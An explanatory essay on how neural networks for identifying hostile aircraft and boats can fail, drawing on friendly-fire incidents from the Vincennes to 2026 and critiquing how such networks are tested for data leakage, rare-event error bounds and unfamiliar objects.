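| 100% | 100% | 1% |

Even a 10% chance of a fault removes most of the evidence that silence provides. In the last row, silence provides none, so the crew knows only what it knew at the start, that two of the 202 aircraft are enemies.

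U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), doesn't mention the equipment faults. It blames a lack of joint training and cohesion among the ships, and a crew that didn't challenge its captain's decisions forcefully enough. The full investigation gives more weight to the faults but still holds the captain responsible, because other available information should have stopped the shot. The human and equipment failures are connected, because the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the carrier's group, and nobody had told the people who relied on the IFF system about its faults. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system.

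A neural network would have the same problem and could easily make it worse. If its training data came from days when the IFF worked, nearly all the aircraft that didn't reply would be enemies, and the network would learn to treat silence as strong evidence of hostility. Programmers often fill in missing values with zeros. If zero also stands for "no reply", the network can't distinguish an aircraft that didn't reply to a query from one that nobody queried.

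Designers can prevent some of these errors by giving the network separate inputs for whether a query was sent, whether a reply came back and how old the last reply is. The age matters because a jet at 250 metres a second travels 45 kilometres in three minutes, and by then its old reply may appear on the screen next to a different aircraft. The training data also need examples of faults, which designers can create by deleting replies from recorded tracks. They should do this for all aircraft at once as well as for single aircraft, since a fault on the ship affects the replies from every aircraft.

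Software could also keep count of how many known friendly aircraft are answering IFF, which the Gettysburg's crew failed to do. If the share falls from 98% to 60%, silence is only 2.5 times as common among enemies as among friends, instead of 50 times, and the software can adjust the score within seconds. The count doesn't require a neural network. Biswas and Nene's network has no identity inputs, so an IFF fault can't mislead it, but it would have to distinguish a returning jet from a missile by position alone.

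### Identity on the wrong track and misread motion

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The captain had less than five minutes to identify the aircraft.

Shortly after takeoff, a member of the ship's crew queried the aircraft and saw a reply in Mode 2, which only military aircraft use. American intelligence associated the code with Iranian F-14 fighters, so he announced an F-14. The airliner wasn't transmitting in Mode 2. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), the reply may have come from another aircraft. The equipment accepted replies only from a certain range,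 which the operator had set to cover the airfield and had to adjust by hand to follow the airliner. The airliner was approaching the ship at five or six miles a minute, so if he left the setting alone for two minutes, he would be receiving replies from an area about ten miles behind it.

The crew also misread the airliner's motion. It was climbing, and had passed 13,000 feet when the captain gave the order to fire, but in the last half minute he heard that it was descending, as an attacker might. The investigators couldn't explain this. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes a mix-up that may have contributed. The Vincennes had first tracked the airliner as number 4474, but its computer then switched to 4131, the number a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was using for the same aircraft. The computer reassigned 4474 to an American jet far away. When the captain asked about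 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet, while the airliner was flying at 360 knots.

The Vincennes had good enough data to identify the aircraft correctly. The investigation found that its Aegis system had recorded the flight accurately, and the U.S. Naval Institute writes that the track "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". The captain of the Sides, who followed the same track, saw a steady climb and no sign of a fighter's radar, and concluded that it was an airliner. He kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its better radar, had a clearer picture.

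A network that reads altitude straight from the track would remove the second error, because nobody would have to ask for a track by number or relay the answer by voice. But any program that compares two successive altitudes can do the same. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the investigation, suggested the simpler remedy of showing on the ship's large displays whether an aircraft is ascending or descending.

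If the surveillance system made the first error and attached an F-14's transponder reply to an airliner's track, the network would process the reply as the airliner's. This error also has to be corrected before the data reach the network. The time a reply takes to arrive shows how far away the transponder is, so software can reject a reply that comes from ten miles behind the aircraft that supposedly sent it.

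Correcting both errors might not have saved the airliner. The chairman argued that the F-14 label made little difference, because the crew had already listed the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile" and would have continued to treat it that way. The aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and didn't answer radio warnings. This argument is convincing about the label but weaker about the altitude, because the chairman himself accepted that a climb or a descent could be a significant indicator. He only thought it unlikely that this one item had been decisive.

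Some of the other evidence against the airliner was very weak. It was three or four miles from the centre of its air corridor, which the captain considered unusual for a commercial flight, but the corridor was 20 miles wide. It was also 27 minutes behind any scheduled departure, but airliners often run late. A network trained on a few months of traffic from Bandar Abbas could have learned how often harmless flights leave late or stray from the centre line, while the captain had to rely on his impression of how often they did.

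### Classification rules drawn too broadly

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait. According to the British accident summary, quoted by The Register (2004), the battery misidentified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The second was a US Navy F/A-18, which the system classified as a ballistic missile.

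Patriot's software classified a track by comparing its flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria. The British board of inquiry found that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types in use worldwide and should have been much tighter, based on the threat known to exist in Iraq. The Tornado, which was descending towards the battery and gave no IFF reply, met all the criteria. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and fired in self-defence.

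The Defense Science Board's 2005 report on Patriot's performance emphasised other causes. It found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that batteries had too little contact with the rest of the air defence system. The published summary doesn't discuss how broad the criteria were, but it says that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks and was a poor match for this war. In 30 days, the batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

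With that much friendly traffic, even very rare errors become likely. If each of the about 60 batteries had observed every flight once, they would have made almost 2.5 million observations. An error rate of one in a million would then produce two or three misidentified aircraft. The real number of observations is unknown, but the board also estimated it to be in the millions.

The broader the criteria for a missile, the more friendly aircraft match them. Suppose that broad criteria match one friendly flight in 1,000 at some point, and tight criteria match one in 20,000. Over 41,000 flights, the broad criteria would produce 41 false missile classifications and the tight ones about two. However, tight criteria would miss a type of missile that nobody expected Iraq to have. A designer who doesn't know where a system will be used has good reason to include every missile in the world, so somebody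 has to narrow the criteria before each deployment.

A neural network has no written criteria, but it can still define the hostile class too broadly. For example, a network that uses only speed might be trained on missiles flying at 500 to 900 metres a second and aircraft flying at up to 250. No training example lies between 250 and 500, so the boundary between the two classes could fall anywhere in that gap, for instance at 375. The network would then classify a fighter flying at 400 metres a second as a missile, although no missile in the data was that slow. With dozens of inputs, there are far more such gaps, and nobody can see them on a graph.

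Training the network on examples of fast friendly jets would close this gap. To find other gaps, testers would have to feed it thousands of invented tracks and see which ones it classifies as missiles, whereas the British investigators could read Patriot's criteria.

### Sensor misalignment

On 8 January 2020, an air defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which had just taken off from the city's main airport, and killed all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked American bases in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting a counterattack. Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the unit's crew had moved their vehicle without realigning its radar with north afterwards, so the directions it showed were wrong by just over 100 degrees. The departing airliner therefore seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator tried to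 report the target to his command centre, but the message didn't get through, and he fired without permission.

This account is less certain than those of the American cases, because it depends on what Iran's military told Iran's investigators. A Canadian government team that examined the shootdown found no evidence that anyone had planned it, but complained that Iran had offered little proof of its explanation. The team also blamed Iranian authorities for leaving the airspace open to airliners that night.

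Suppose an airliner is 12 kilometres east and 16 kilometres south of a radar, so it is 20 kilometres away to the south-east. If the radar's bearings are off by 105 degrees clockwise, the screen shows the airliner about 18.5 kilometres west and 7.5 kilometres south. The distance, altitude and speed are still correct, and if the airliner is flying towards the radar, it still appears to be. But it appears almost 32 kilometres from its real position, far from the airport and the air routes that would explain what it is doing.

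The effect of this error on a neural network would depend on the network's inputs. Distance, altitude and closing speed don't depend on the radar's alignment, so if these were the only inputs, the airliner's score wouldn't change. Biswas and Nene's network uses raw coordinates, and its score could change completely if most of the attackers in its training data came from the west. Even an error of two degrees shifts an aircraft's measured position by 3.5 kilometres at a distance of 100 kilometres, which may be enough to make a friendly jet appear to be outside the lane for returning flights.

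A program could detect a misaligned radar by comparing its tracks with the positions that most airliners broadcast, because the misalignment turns all the tracks by the same angle. Two or three airliners would be enough, and the program could warn the crew before it scores anything. Broadcasts can be false, but a forger would have to fake them consistently for every aircraft in view. Detecting the fault is better than training the network on copies of each scene turned by random angles. That training would teach the network to ignore the alignment, but also to ignore whether an aircraft came from the direction of the airport, which is some of the best evidence that it is harmless.

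### Recent losses without a known cause

Two incidents from 2026 can't yet be assigned to any of these causes. On 2 March, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, says that Kuwaiti air defences shot the fighters down by mistake and that the cause is under investigation. In May, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed them as friendly-fire losses, and no findings have appeared since.

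It isn't certain what kind of weapon hit the F-15Es. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed officials blame the pilot of a Kuwaiti fighter, who allegedly fired three missiles soon after Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace. Both types of aircraft carry IFF, so a fault or a wrong code might explain why the F-15Es seemed unidentified, but not why the pilot fired. Western air forces normally require a pilot to visually identify an aircraft that can't be identified any other way. A video described in The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) seems to show the fighter close enough for the pilot to do this, but nobody has confirmed that the video is genuine.

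On 4 December, an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile attacks on ships and American forces. The pilot ejected and is in good condition. Two days later, CENTCOM gave its preliminary assessment that the cause was "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. It was unclear at that point whether anything had hit the F-16 (Slayton, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, 2026). An unnamed official confirmed that American forces had fired on it (The Daily News, *‘Incorrect targeting’ cited in US jet crash*, 2026). The full investigation is still under way, and nothing published so far indicates why the other crew mistook the F-16 for an enemy.

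Both incidents happened during or just after an attack, as did those involving the Gettysburg and the Vincennes. This fits the earlier point that a crew expecting enemies needs less evidence to judge an object hostile, but it doesn't show which evidence misled the pilots. Until the investigations are published, neither case provides much evidence about what a better system would have prevented.

### Objects missing from the training data

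Learned systems also have their own weakness with objects that nobody thought to include in the training data. Party balloons may be an example. In February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection fired a laser borrowed from the Army at an object near El Paso, Texas, that it took for a Mexican drug cartel's drone. The aviation authority then closed the airspace over the city for several hours.

The reports disagree about what the object was. In Michigan Public's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026), an unnamed official says it now appears to have been a foil party balloon. ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026) cites two people with direct knowledge of the shooting, one of whom also called it a balloon. But the transportation secretary announced that a cartel drone had entered American airspace and that the threat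 was over. Two weeks later, *Our heads are exploding* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) reported that the laser had hit nothing. It is plausible that the object was a balloon, but no official has confirmed this on the record.

The agency had good reason to expect drones, because officials had counted more than 27,000 within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, or nearly 150 a day. An operator who sees that many drones may well assume that the next small object is also a drone.

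More is known about a second shooting near El Paso, in late February, when the military used the same type of laser to destroy a drone that turned out to belong to Customs and Border Protection. *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) reports that American officials confirmed this, although the government's joint statement mentions only a "seemingly threatening" aircraft in military airspace. According to DroneXL (2026), which cites the New York Times, the agency hadn't told the military that it was flying a drone there. The cause was missing identity data, as on the Gettysburg, but here the equipment may have worked perfectly. A neural network without a list of the agency's flights would have made the same mistake.

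A network can also assign a high probability to the wrong class when an object, such as the balloon, resembles none of its classes. Suppose that a network sorts small objects into drones, birds and light aircraft. It calculates a sum for each class and converts the three sums into probabilities with an exponential formula (softmax). A typical drone gets sums of 8 for drone, 5 for bird and 4 for aircraft, which makes the probability of a drone 94%. A balloon gets 1, −2 and −3, but the probability of a drone is again 94%, because the formula depends only on the differences between the sums. The balloon's low sums were a hint that it might not fit any class, but this information is lost in the probabilities.

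The score can even become more extreme as an object becomes less like the training data. A simple network trained on boats travelling at up to 20 metres a second might calculate the hostility score from speed v as σ(0.4v − 6). A boat at 10 metres a second would then score 0.12, one at 20 would score 0.88, and a racing boat at 40 would score 0.99995. In Biswas and Nene's network, the hidden units level off at 0 or 1 for very large inputs, so the score of an object far outside the training data settles at a fixed value. That value could be anywhere between 0 and 1, and no training example has tested it.

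One remedy is a second program that measures how much a track differs from the most similar training examples and labels it "unfamiliar" when the difference is too great. The crew then has to find out what the object is, since a new type of attack drone would be just as unfamiliar as a balloon. The program can also miss an unusual object if the inputs don't capture what makes it unusual. For example, a balloon drifting in a fresh breeze may look like a slow drone if the only inputs are speed and altitude. Adding the wind as an input would help, because a balloon moves with the wind and a drone usually doesn't.

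### Innocent behaviour that resembles an attack

More training data can't help if a harmless object behaves just as an attacker would. The aircraft in the investigated cases had all just taken off or were on their way home. The Super Hornets had to fly towards the ships to land, and the Airbus had to cross the Gulf to reach Dubai. Defended areas often contain runways, harbours or aircraft carriers, so many friendly and civil objects head straight for them every day.

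Additional measurements can separate some of these objects, but often not all of them. Suppose 200 friendly jets return to a carrier and two missiles attack it. Twenty kilometres out, 190 of the jets have slowed to land, while the other ten and the missiles are still flying at 250 metres a second. A network that uses speed can give the 190 slow jets a low score. For the remaining 12 objects, the correct score is 2/12, or 0.17, unless something else distinguishes them.

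Waiting might help, because the ten jets also have to slow down eventually. But a missile at that speed covers 20 kilometres in 80 seconds, so each additional 20 seconds of observation uses up a quarter of the time available to stop it. A network can save some of this time by calculating faster than a crew can talk, which would have been useful on the Vincennes, but it still has to wait for the jet to slow down.

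Opponents may also imitate civil traffic, so designers can't give a hostility score of zero to every object that behaves like an airliner. As a result, real airliners always carry a small risk of causing a false alarm.

### Distribution shift

A network can also misclassify familiar objects when conditions change, because the data it receives in use then differ from the data it learned from. This difference is called distribution shift. An example from older automation is the Patriot system in 2003, which was designed for heavy missile attacks but operated in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

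A seasonal change in harmless traffic can greatly increase false alarms. Suppose a network learned in winter that attackers approach a harbour at more than 14 metres a second. Harmless boats average 8 metres a second in winter, with a standard deviation of 2, so 14 is three standard deviations above the average. If the speeds follow a bell curve, about one harmless boat in 740 exceeds this limit. In summer, jet skis and speedboats raise the average to 11 and the standard deviation to 3. The limit is then only one standard deviation above the average, and nearly one harmless boat in six exceeds it. With 1,000 harmless boats a week, weekly false alarms rise from one or two to about 160, although neither the attackers nor the network has changed.

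The base-rate correction from the previous section doesn't fix this, because it works only if harmless boats behave as they did in the training data. A crew would probably see the reason at once, or would have read about the regatta. The network has no input for the season, and its scores look as definite in July as in January.

An attack also causes shifts by changing how objects behave. Many of these changes affect harmless traffic more than attackers, so they tend to produce false alarms when the crew has the least time to question a high score.

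Repairing equipment can also cause a shift in the data. If a ship's IFF failed so often that 40% of friendly aircraft seemed silent, a network trained on its data would correctly learn to give silence little weight as evidence of hostility. After a repair, silence would be strong evidence again, but the network would still give it little weight and might miss attackers. If the fault returned, a network trained after the repair would give silence too much weight and might rate friendly aircraft as hostile.

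## Testing the network on recorded data

Biswas and Nene randomly divided the data from their single set of 494 simulated scenes into 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. Their network labelled every object in the test data correctly. They report similar results on other simulated scenarios but give no figures. A network could get a perfect score on this test and still fail in a real attack.

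The word "validation" can be misleading because it has two meanings. In machine learning, it usually means checking the network during training. After each round, the program measures the network's error on the validation part of the data, and it stops when that error no longer falls, because more training would only fit the quirks of the training examples. Biswas and Nene used their 20% only to decide when to stop. In engineering, validating a system means showing that it is fit for its purpose. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses the word in both senses, for the data that guide training and for the question of whether data suit the intended mission.

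### Test scenes that repeat training scenes

A test part should contain situations that the network wasn't trained on. Biswas and Nene's probably doesn't, whichever way they divided the data. Their text suggests that they first made the reordered copies of each scene and then split the rows. Each scene has 120 orderings. For any row in the test part, the other 119 orderings of the same scene fall at random into the three parts, so on average 70% of them, or about 83, leak into the training part.

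Many of the copies are nearly identical to the test row, differing only in which inputs the vessels occupy. If the attacker is object 1 in the test row, it is also object 1 in 23 of the other orderings, and about 16 of those are in the training part. Those training rows contain the same attacker in the same place and the same input, together with the right answer, and only the bystanders have swapped inputs.

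If Biswas and Nene instead split the scenes before reordering them, the 49 test scenes have no copies in the training part. But a random split can still put consecutive scenes from the log in different parts. The chance that at least one of the two scenes next to a test scene is in the training part is 1 − 0.3² = 91%. Biswas and Nene don't give the time between scenes, but if it is ten seconds, a boat moving at 15 metres a second travels only 150 metres from one scene to the next.

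How much leakage inflates a network's test accuracy depends partly on the network's size. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had (2026), in *Protocol before progress*, measured this for programs that predict where a ship will be in an hour. They used a month of ship broadcasts from Danish waters and another from the coast off Houston. When no vessel appeared in both the training and the test data, a model with about 7 million weights was off by 2.2 kilometres on average. Its error fell by about a quarter when the same vessels could appear in both, although it was no better at predicting unfamiliar ships. The error of a model with 0.43 million weights fell by 2% or less. In a further experiment on the Danish data, they found that the large model's gain came from training on the test vessels' past voyages.

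Biswas and Nene don't give the number of hidden units, but a network with ten would have only 165 adjustable numbers and could hardly memorise 494 separate scenes. The copies may therefore have contributed less to the perfect result than their number suggests. In that case, the network probably did well because the scenes are easy. The land to be protected is always at the right edge of the screen, and if the scenes come from one or two simulated attacks, a rule as simple as "the object furthest to the right is hostile" might fit most of them. A randomly chosen test set would come from the same attacks, so the rule would work there too.

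Artificial examples can leak information between training and validation data even when the designer keeps each vessel's trips together. Nielsen (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Classification of Vessel Types in Straits Using AIS Tracks*, sorted 1,910 trips through the Baltic into five ship types and kept each vessel's trips on one side of the main split between training and test data. Nielsen then blended real trips into artificial ones to even out the types in the training data. In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the training data and checks the result on the rest, the best method's accuracy was 91.2% before the blending and 97.2% after it. On the untouched test trips, the accuracy was 92.2%.

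Nielsen attributes the jump to the more even mix of types, but the method recognised 92.5% of each type on average in the test trips, which is the accuracy it would have had with an even mix. A likelier explanation is that blends of the same real trips were used for both training and testing in each check, as Biswas and Nene's reordered scenes probably were.

### Holding out whole episodes

Testers can prevent this by dividing the data by hostile episode before doing anything else, so that all scenes, vessels and copies from one attack go into either the training data or the test data. With 20 recorded attacks, they can train on 19, test on the remaining one, and repeat this until every attack has been used as the test. If the program fills gaps or rescales speeds using averages, these must come only from the 19 training attacks.

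Holding out individual vessels isn't enough to test a network that scores all objects together. In Raisi and Nazarzehi Had's Danish data, 73% of the ships near a held-out ship were also in the training data. They found that this overlap had no measurable effect on the error, but the model they tested made almost no use of neighbouring ships, whereas Biswas and Nene's network uses every object's position for every score.

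A held-out attack can still resemble the others if the same group carried it out in the same harbour, so testers should also hold out larger parts of the data:

| Held out | What the result measures |
|---|---|
| One attack | Performance on another attack of a familiar kind |
| One harbour | Performance at a new place |
| The latest six months | Performance after traffic and tactics have changed |
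| One armed group | Performance against a new opponent |

Testing in a new place can raise a model's error much more than testing on a new vessel. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had also trained their models on one side of the Houston area and tested them on the other. The large model's error rose from 2.2 to 24.6 kilometres because 99.9% of the test cases lay at longitudes that the training data didn't cover. The small model used relative instead of absolute positions, and its error rose only from 2.8 to 3.8 kilometres. Biswas and Nene's network takes raw coordinates, so it could fail just as badly at a second harbour, and testing on a random split of the data wouldn't reveal this.

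Testing on a later period doesn't replace the other tests. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had split the data by date but let the same vessels appear in both the training and test sets. The large model's error was still 13% lower than with new vessels on the Danish data, though only 2% lower on the American data.

The Department of Defense advises testers to check that the training and test data are statistically similar. That is sensible for measuring how well a network has learned, since test data without night attacks can't show how it performs at night. Data from a harbour left out of training is also useful, because that harbour differs from the others. Testers should report results for similar and different data side by side. A large gap between them means the network depends on familiar conditions.

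The test data also have to stay unused until the design is final. A designer who tries 20 networks on the test data and keeps the best one has used them as validation data. The threshold should be fixed before testing for the same reason. The Department of Defense suggests setting aside additional test data for outside testers, which also protects against designers looking at the test data early.

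### What to report instead of accuracy

When attacks are rare, accuracy has the same weakness as the Brier score. A program that never raises an alarm scores almost perfectly, as the Department of Defense also points out. Suppose testers run a network on 30 ordinary days in a harbour with 1,000 vessels a day, and on 20 attacks, none of which was used to develop it. It raises 90 false alarms and misses eight attacks, which makes 98 errors in 30,020 tracks, or 99.67% accuracy. A program that never raises an alarm would miss all 20 attacks but make no other errors, so its accuracy would be 99.93%.

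A more detailed report on the same invented test would be far more useful:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| False alarms per ordinary day | 3 |
| Pilot boats that set off an alarm | 60 of 300 |
| Other harmless vessels that set off an alarm | 30 of 29,700 |
| Ramming attacks missed | 1 of 12 |
| Drone boat attacks missed | 7 of 8 |
| Detected attacks with at least two minutes' warning | 9 of 12 |

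Three false alarms a day may be tolerable, but one pilot boat in five sets off the alarm. The crew will soon ignore alarms about pilot boats, and an attacker could exploit this by behaving like a pilot boat. The network also barely helps against drone boats. If the crew needs two minutes to respond, 3 of the 12 detections come too late, so the network fails in 11 of the 20 attacks.

False alarms per day are easier to interpret than a percentage. *Review and Simulation-Based Analysis of Artificial Intelligence for Detection and Response* (Volkov, Brechka and colleagues, 2026) gives a false alarm rate of 5.6% for a simulated air defence system. If this means that 5.6% of harmless aircraft set off an alarm, an area with 1,000 harmless flights a day would have 56 false alarms a day. If it means that 5.6% of alarms are false, 20 correct alarms would come with about one false alarm.

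Warning time needs its own measure, because a network that first flags a boat ten seconds before the collision still counts as having detected it. *Reliability comparison of vessel trajectory prediction models via Probability of Detection* (2025), which compares programs that predict ship movements on the Rhine, offers a format that testers could adapt. It sorts the cases by traffic situation, such as a ship that meets one vessel while another overtakes it. For each minute ahead, it gives the probability that the prediction error stays within a limit, and a cautious lower estimate of that probability. For a hostility score, testers could give the probability that the alarm has sounded by five, two and one minutes before an attack, for each type of attack.

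Testers should also check calibration on the held-out data, but 20 attacks are too few for a precise check. If nine of ten tracks scoring about 0.9 prove hostile, the observed share matches the score, but the true share of hostile objects among such tracks could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

### How many tracks a test needs

A test without errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If a network errs on a share p of all cases, the chance that it gets n independent cases right is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate for which this chance is below 5%. The limit is where:

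(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

For Biswas and Nene's 49 test scenes, this gives about 6%, so even if the scenes were independent, the network could get one scene in 16 wrong. Counting the 5,928 reordered rows as separate cases would give 0.05%, about 120 times too low. If all the scenes came from a single attack, there would be only one independent case. The exact formula would then give 95%, so the test would rule out only error rates above that.

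Suppose a harbour with 1,000 harmless vessels a day will accept one false alarm every 100 days, or one per 100,000 harmless tracks. To demonstrate that rate, the network has to process 300,000 harmless tracks without a false alarm. A single false alarm raises the required number to about 474,000.

This much harmless traffic does exist. After cleaning, Raisi and Nazarzehi Had's month of Danish data contained 396,662 tracks. But they came from only about 14,000 vessels, or roughly 28 tracks per vessel. A ferry that makes the same crossing every day will probably set off the alarm every time or never, so its 28 tracks provide much less evidence than 28 different ships would. A common approximation for the number of independent cases is:

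n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of tracks per vessel, and ρ is the correlation between the errors on two tracks of the same vessel. If ρ is 0, all 396,662 tracks count, and a test without errors puts an upper limit of about one in 132,000 on the false alarm rate. If ρ is 0.1, only about 108,000 tracks count, and the limit is one in 36,000. If ρ is 1, only one track per vessel counts, and the limit is one in 4,800. Testers can't calculate ρ from a test without errors, so they should also report the most cautious limit.

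Weather, radar faults and fishing seasons affect many vessels at once. If a storm makes the radar tracks jitter, hundreds of boats may set off false alarms on the same day. A month of data includes only a few storms and no change of season, however many tracks it contains.

The numbers are far smaller for attacks. Showing that the network misses at most 10% of attacks takes 30 independent attacks without a miss, and each type of attack needs its own 30. Rare types of harmless object pose the same problem. Nielsen's test trips included only 12 by fishing vessels, so even with a perfect result on them, the error rate could still have been over 20%.

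Artificial anomalies can provide any number of test cases. *AIS-LLM* (2025) creates them by adding position shifts, odd headings and abrupt speed changes to normal ship tracks, but a test on these tracks measures only how well a program finds those three alterations.

### Unfamiliar objects

To find out how a network handles an object like the party balloon near El Paso, testers can leave a whole type of object out of the training data and then include it in the test, where the correct answer is "unknown".

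*Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) describes how a program can use drones' radio signals to decide when to give this answer. For each known type, the program calculates the average distance of its members from the centre of their group. It calls a new drone "unknown" if its distance from the nearest group exceeds that group's average by more than three standard deviations. If members of a group lie at an average distance of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit is 3.5. If the distances follow a bell curve, about one familiar drone in 740 would exceed the limit. The limit therefore controls how many familiar drones are called "unknown", but only a test with unfamiliar drones can measure how many of those pass as familiar.

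A network can do well on familiar objects and still do poorly on such tests. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, simulated radar echoes from spinning rotors. They trained a network on two models of quadcopter, a fixed-wing drone and birds, and left out a racing drone and a six-rotor drone. With their best training method, the network identified 91.1% of the familiar objects correctly, but its AUROC, a measure of how well it distinguished unfamiliar objects from familiar ones, was only 0.557.

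AUROC is the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar object as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect program scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. When only the racing drone was left out, the same method scored 0.245, so the drone looked more familiar than the familiar objects in about three comparisons out of four. With three types left out, the method scored 0.564.

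Kulhandjian and Aslanyan instead emphasise that the network's internal measurements separated the two unfamiliar drones from each other almost perfectly. That would help an analyst who studies new drones after an attack. But a crew first needs to know that a drone is new, and the program was hardly better than chance at recognising this.

### Counting the answer "unknown"

A system that is allowed to answer "unknown" can have a lower error rate simply because it leaves difficult tracks unclassified. Suppose it makes 40 errors on 1,000 tracks. Its designers then let it answer "unknown" for the 100 tracks with the lowest confidence scores, which include 30 of the errors. The remaining 900 tracks have 10 errors, so the error rate falls from 4% to 1.1%. But the crew now has to identify 100 tracks by other means, and if the 1,000 tracks included 20 attackers and 15 of them are in this group, the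 crew has to identify most of the attackers without the system.

Testers should therefore report how often the system abstains, separately for attackers and for each type of harmless object, as well as the errors on the remaining tracks. They should also record how long the answer stays "unknown", because a ten-second delay is much less of a problem for the crew than never getting a clear answer.

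Bhutia and colleagues let their program answer "bomber or airliner" when it couldn't decide between the two, and they count this as correct if the aircraft was either. Under this rule, the program identified 88% of types correctly. The vague answer is less misleading than a wrong guess, and may well be the best one to give a pilot. But a pilot deciding whether to fire needs to know which of the two the aircraft is, so testers should count partial answers separately from exact ones.

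Raisi and Nazarzehi Had found a more extreme example of generous scoring. The published test of one ship prediction model let it make 16 guesses and counted only the closest. This cut its one-hour error on the Danish data from 2.23 to 1.05 kilometres, a bigger effect than having the same vessels in both the training and test data. The same rule cut the error of even a formula that assumed constant speed and course, with random variations added, from 3.56 to 2.21 kilometres.

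### Degraded sensors

Testers can also use recorded data to check how bad measurements affect a network, by altering a recording and running it again. They can delete IFF replies, drop every second radar report, shift all bearings by a few degrees or add random errors to the positions. The objects and their true identities stay the same, so any change in the scores comes from the altered measurements.

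Volkov and colleagues report that a network for recognising drones and aircraft in simulated camera images was right 94.3% of the time in normal weather and 86.7% in fog and rain. The error rate therefore more than doubled, from 5.7% to 13.3%. Retraining on new examples brought the average accuracy to 91.5%. These figures don't apply to radar tracks, which fog hardly affects, but they illustrate why testers should report each condition separately. If fog and rain occurred on one day in ten, the combined accuracy would be 93.5%, which would hide the higher error rate in bad weather.

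Testers should compare the two runs track by track. Suppose a network raises ten false alarms on a clean recording and ten on the same recording with position errors of 100 metres added. The rate hasn't changed, but if eight of the ten alarms now concern different vessels, small measurement errors largely determine which harmless boats the crew will stop. The Department of Defense warns that small changes in a trained model's input can cause large changes in its output, and that extreme errors are more common than in classical statistics. It also recommends testing whether performance declines gradually or breaks down suddenly at the edge of familiar conditions. For a radar network, testers could raise the position error in steps from 50 to 400 metres and look for the step at which false alarms jump.

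### A recent claim

Taşdemir and Atan (2026), in *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks*, describe a network that calculates a threat score for an aircraft from 26 inputs, including speed, altitude and IFF status. In the best test, its scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the correct ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Their claim sounds as strong as Biswas and Nene's. They conclude that the network predicts threat levels with high accuracy and could help air defences prioritise targets automatically.

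The data are 223 targets from the results tables of 56 earlier studies. The studies supplied only 1,552 of the 5,798 input values. Taşdemir and Atan filled in the other 4,246 (73%) from similar targets, judging similarity partly by threat score. The inputs therefore contain information that no real sensor could provide about the score the network is supposed to predict. They also filled the gaps before randomly dividing the targets into training and test sets, so values from each set could influence the other. Targets from the same study could also end up in both sets.

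Each correct answer is the geometric mean of the score in the original study and a weighted sum of the 26 inputs. A high correlation therefore means that the network can imitate a calculation that depends partly on its own inputs. None of the targets has a recorded outcome, so the test can't produce a false alarm rate, a miss rate or a warning time.

Taşdemir and Atan used the test set, which contains about 45 targets, to choose the number of hidden units. Networks with 5 and 15 units reached correlations of 0.89 and 0.91. Two runs with 10 units reached 0.95 and 0.96, and Taşdemir and Atan report the higher value as their main result.

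Even at face value, the result is too imprecise for ranking targets. The mean squared error of 0.0025 corresponds to a typical error of √0.0025 = 0.05. In Taşdemir and Atan's example with five enemy aircraft, a bomber scores 0.73 and the other four score between 0.59 and 0.64. That range is no wider than the typical error, so the order of those four could easily be wrong.

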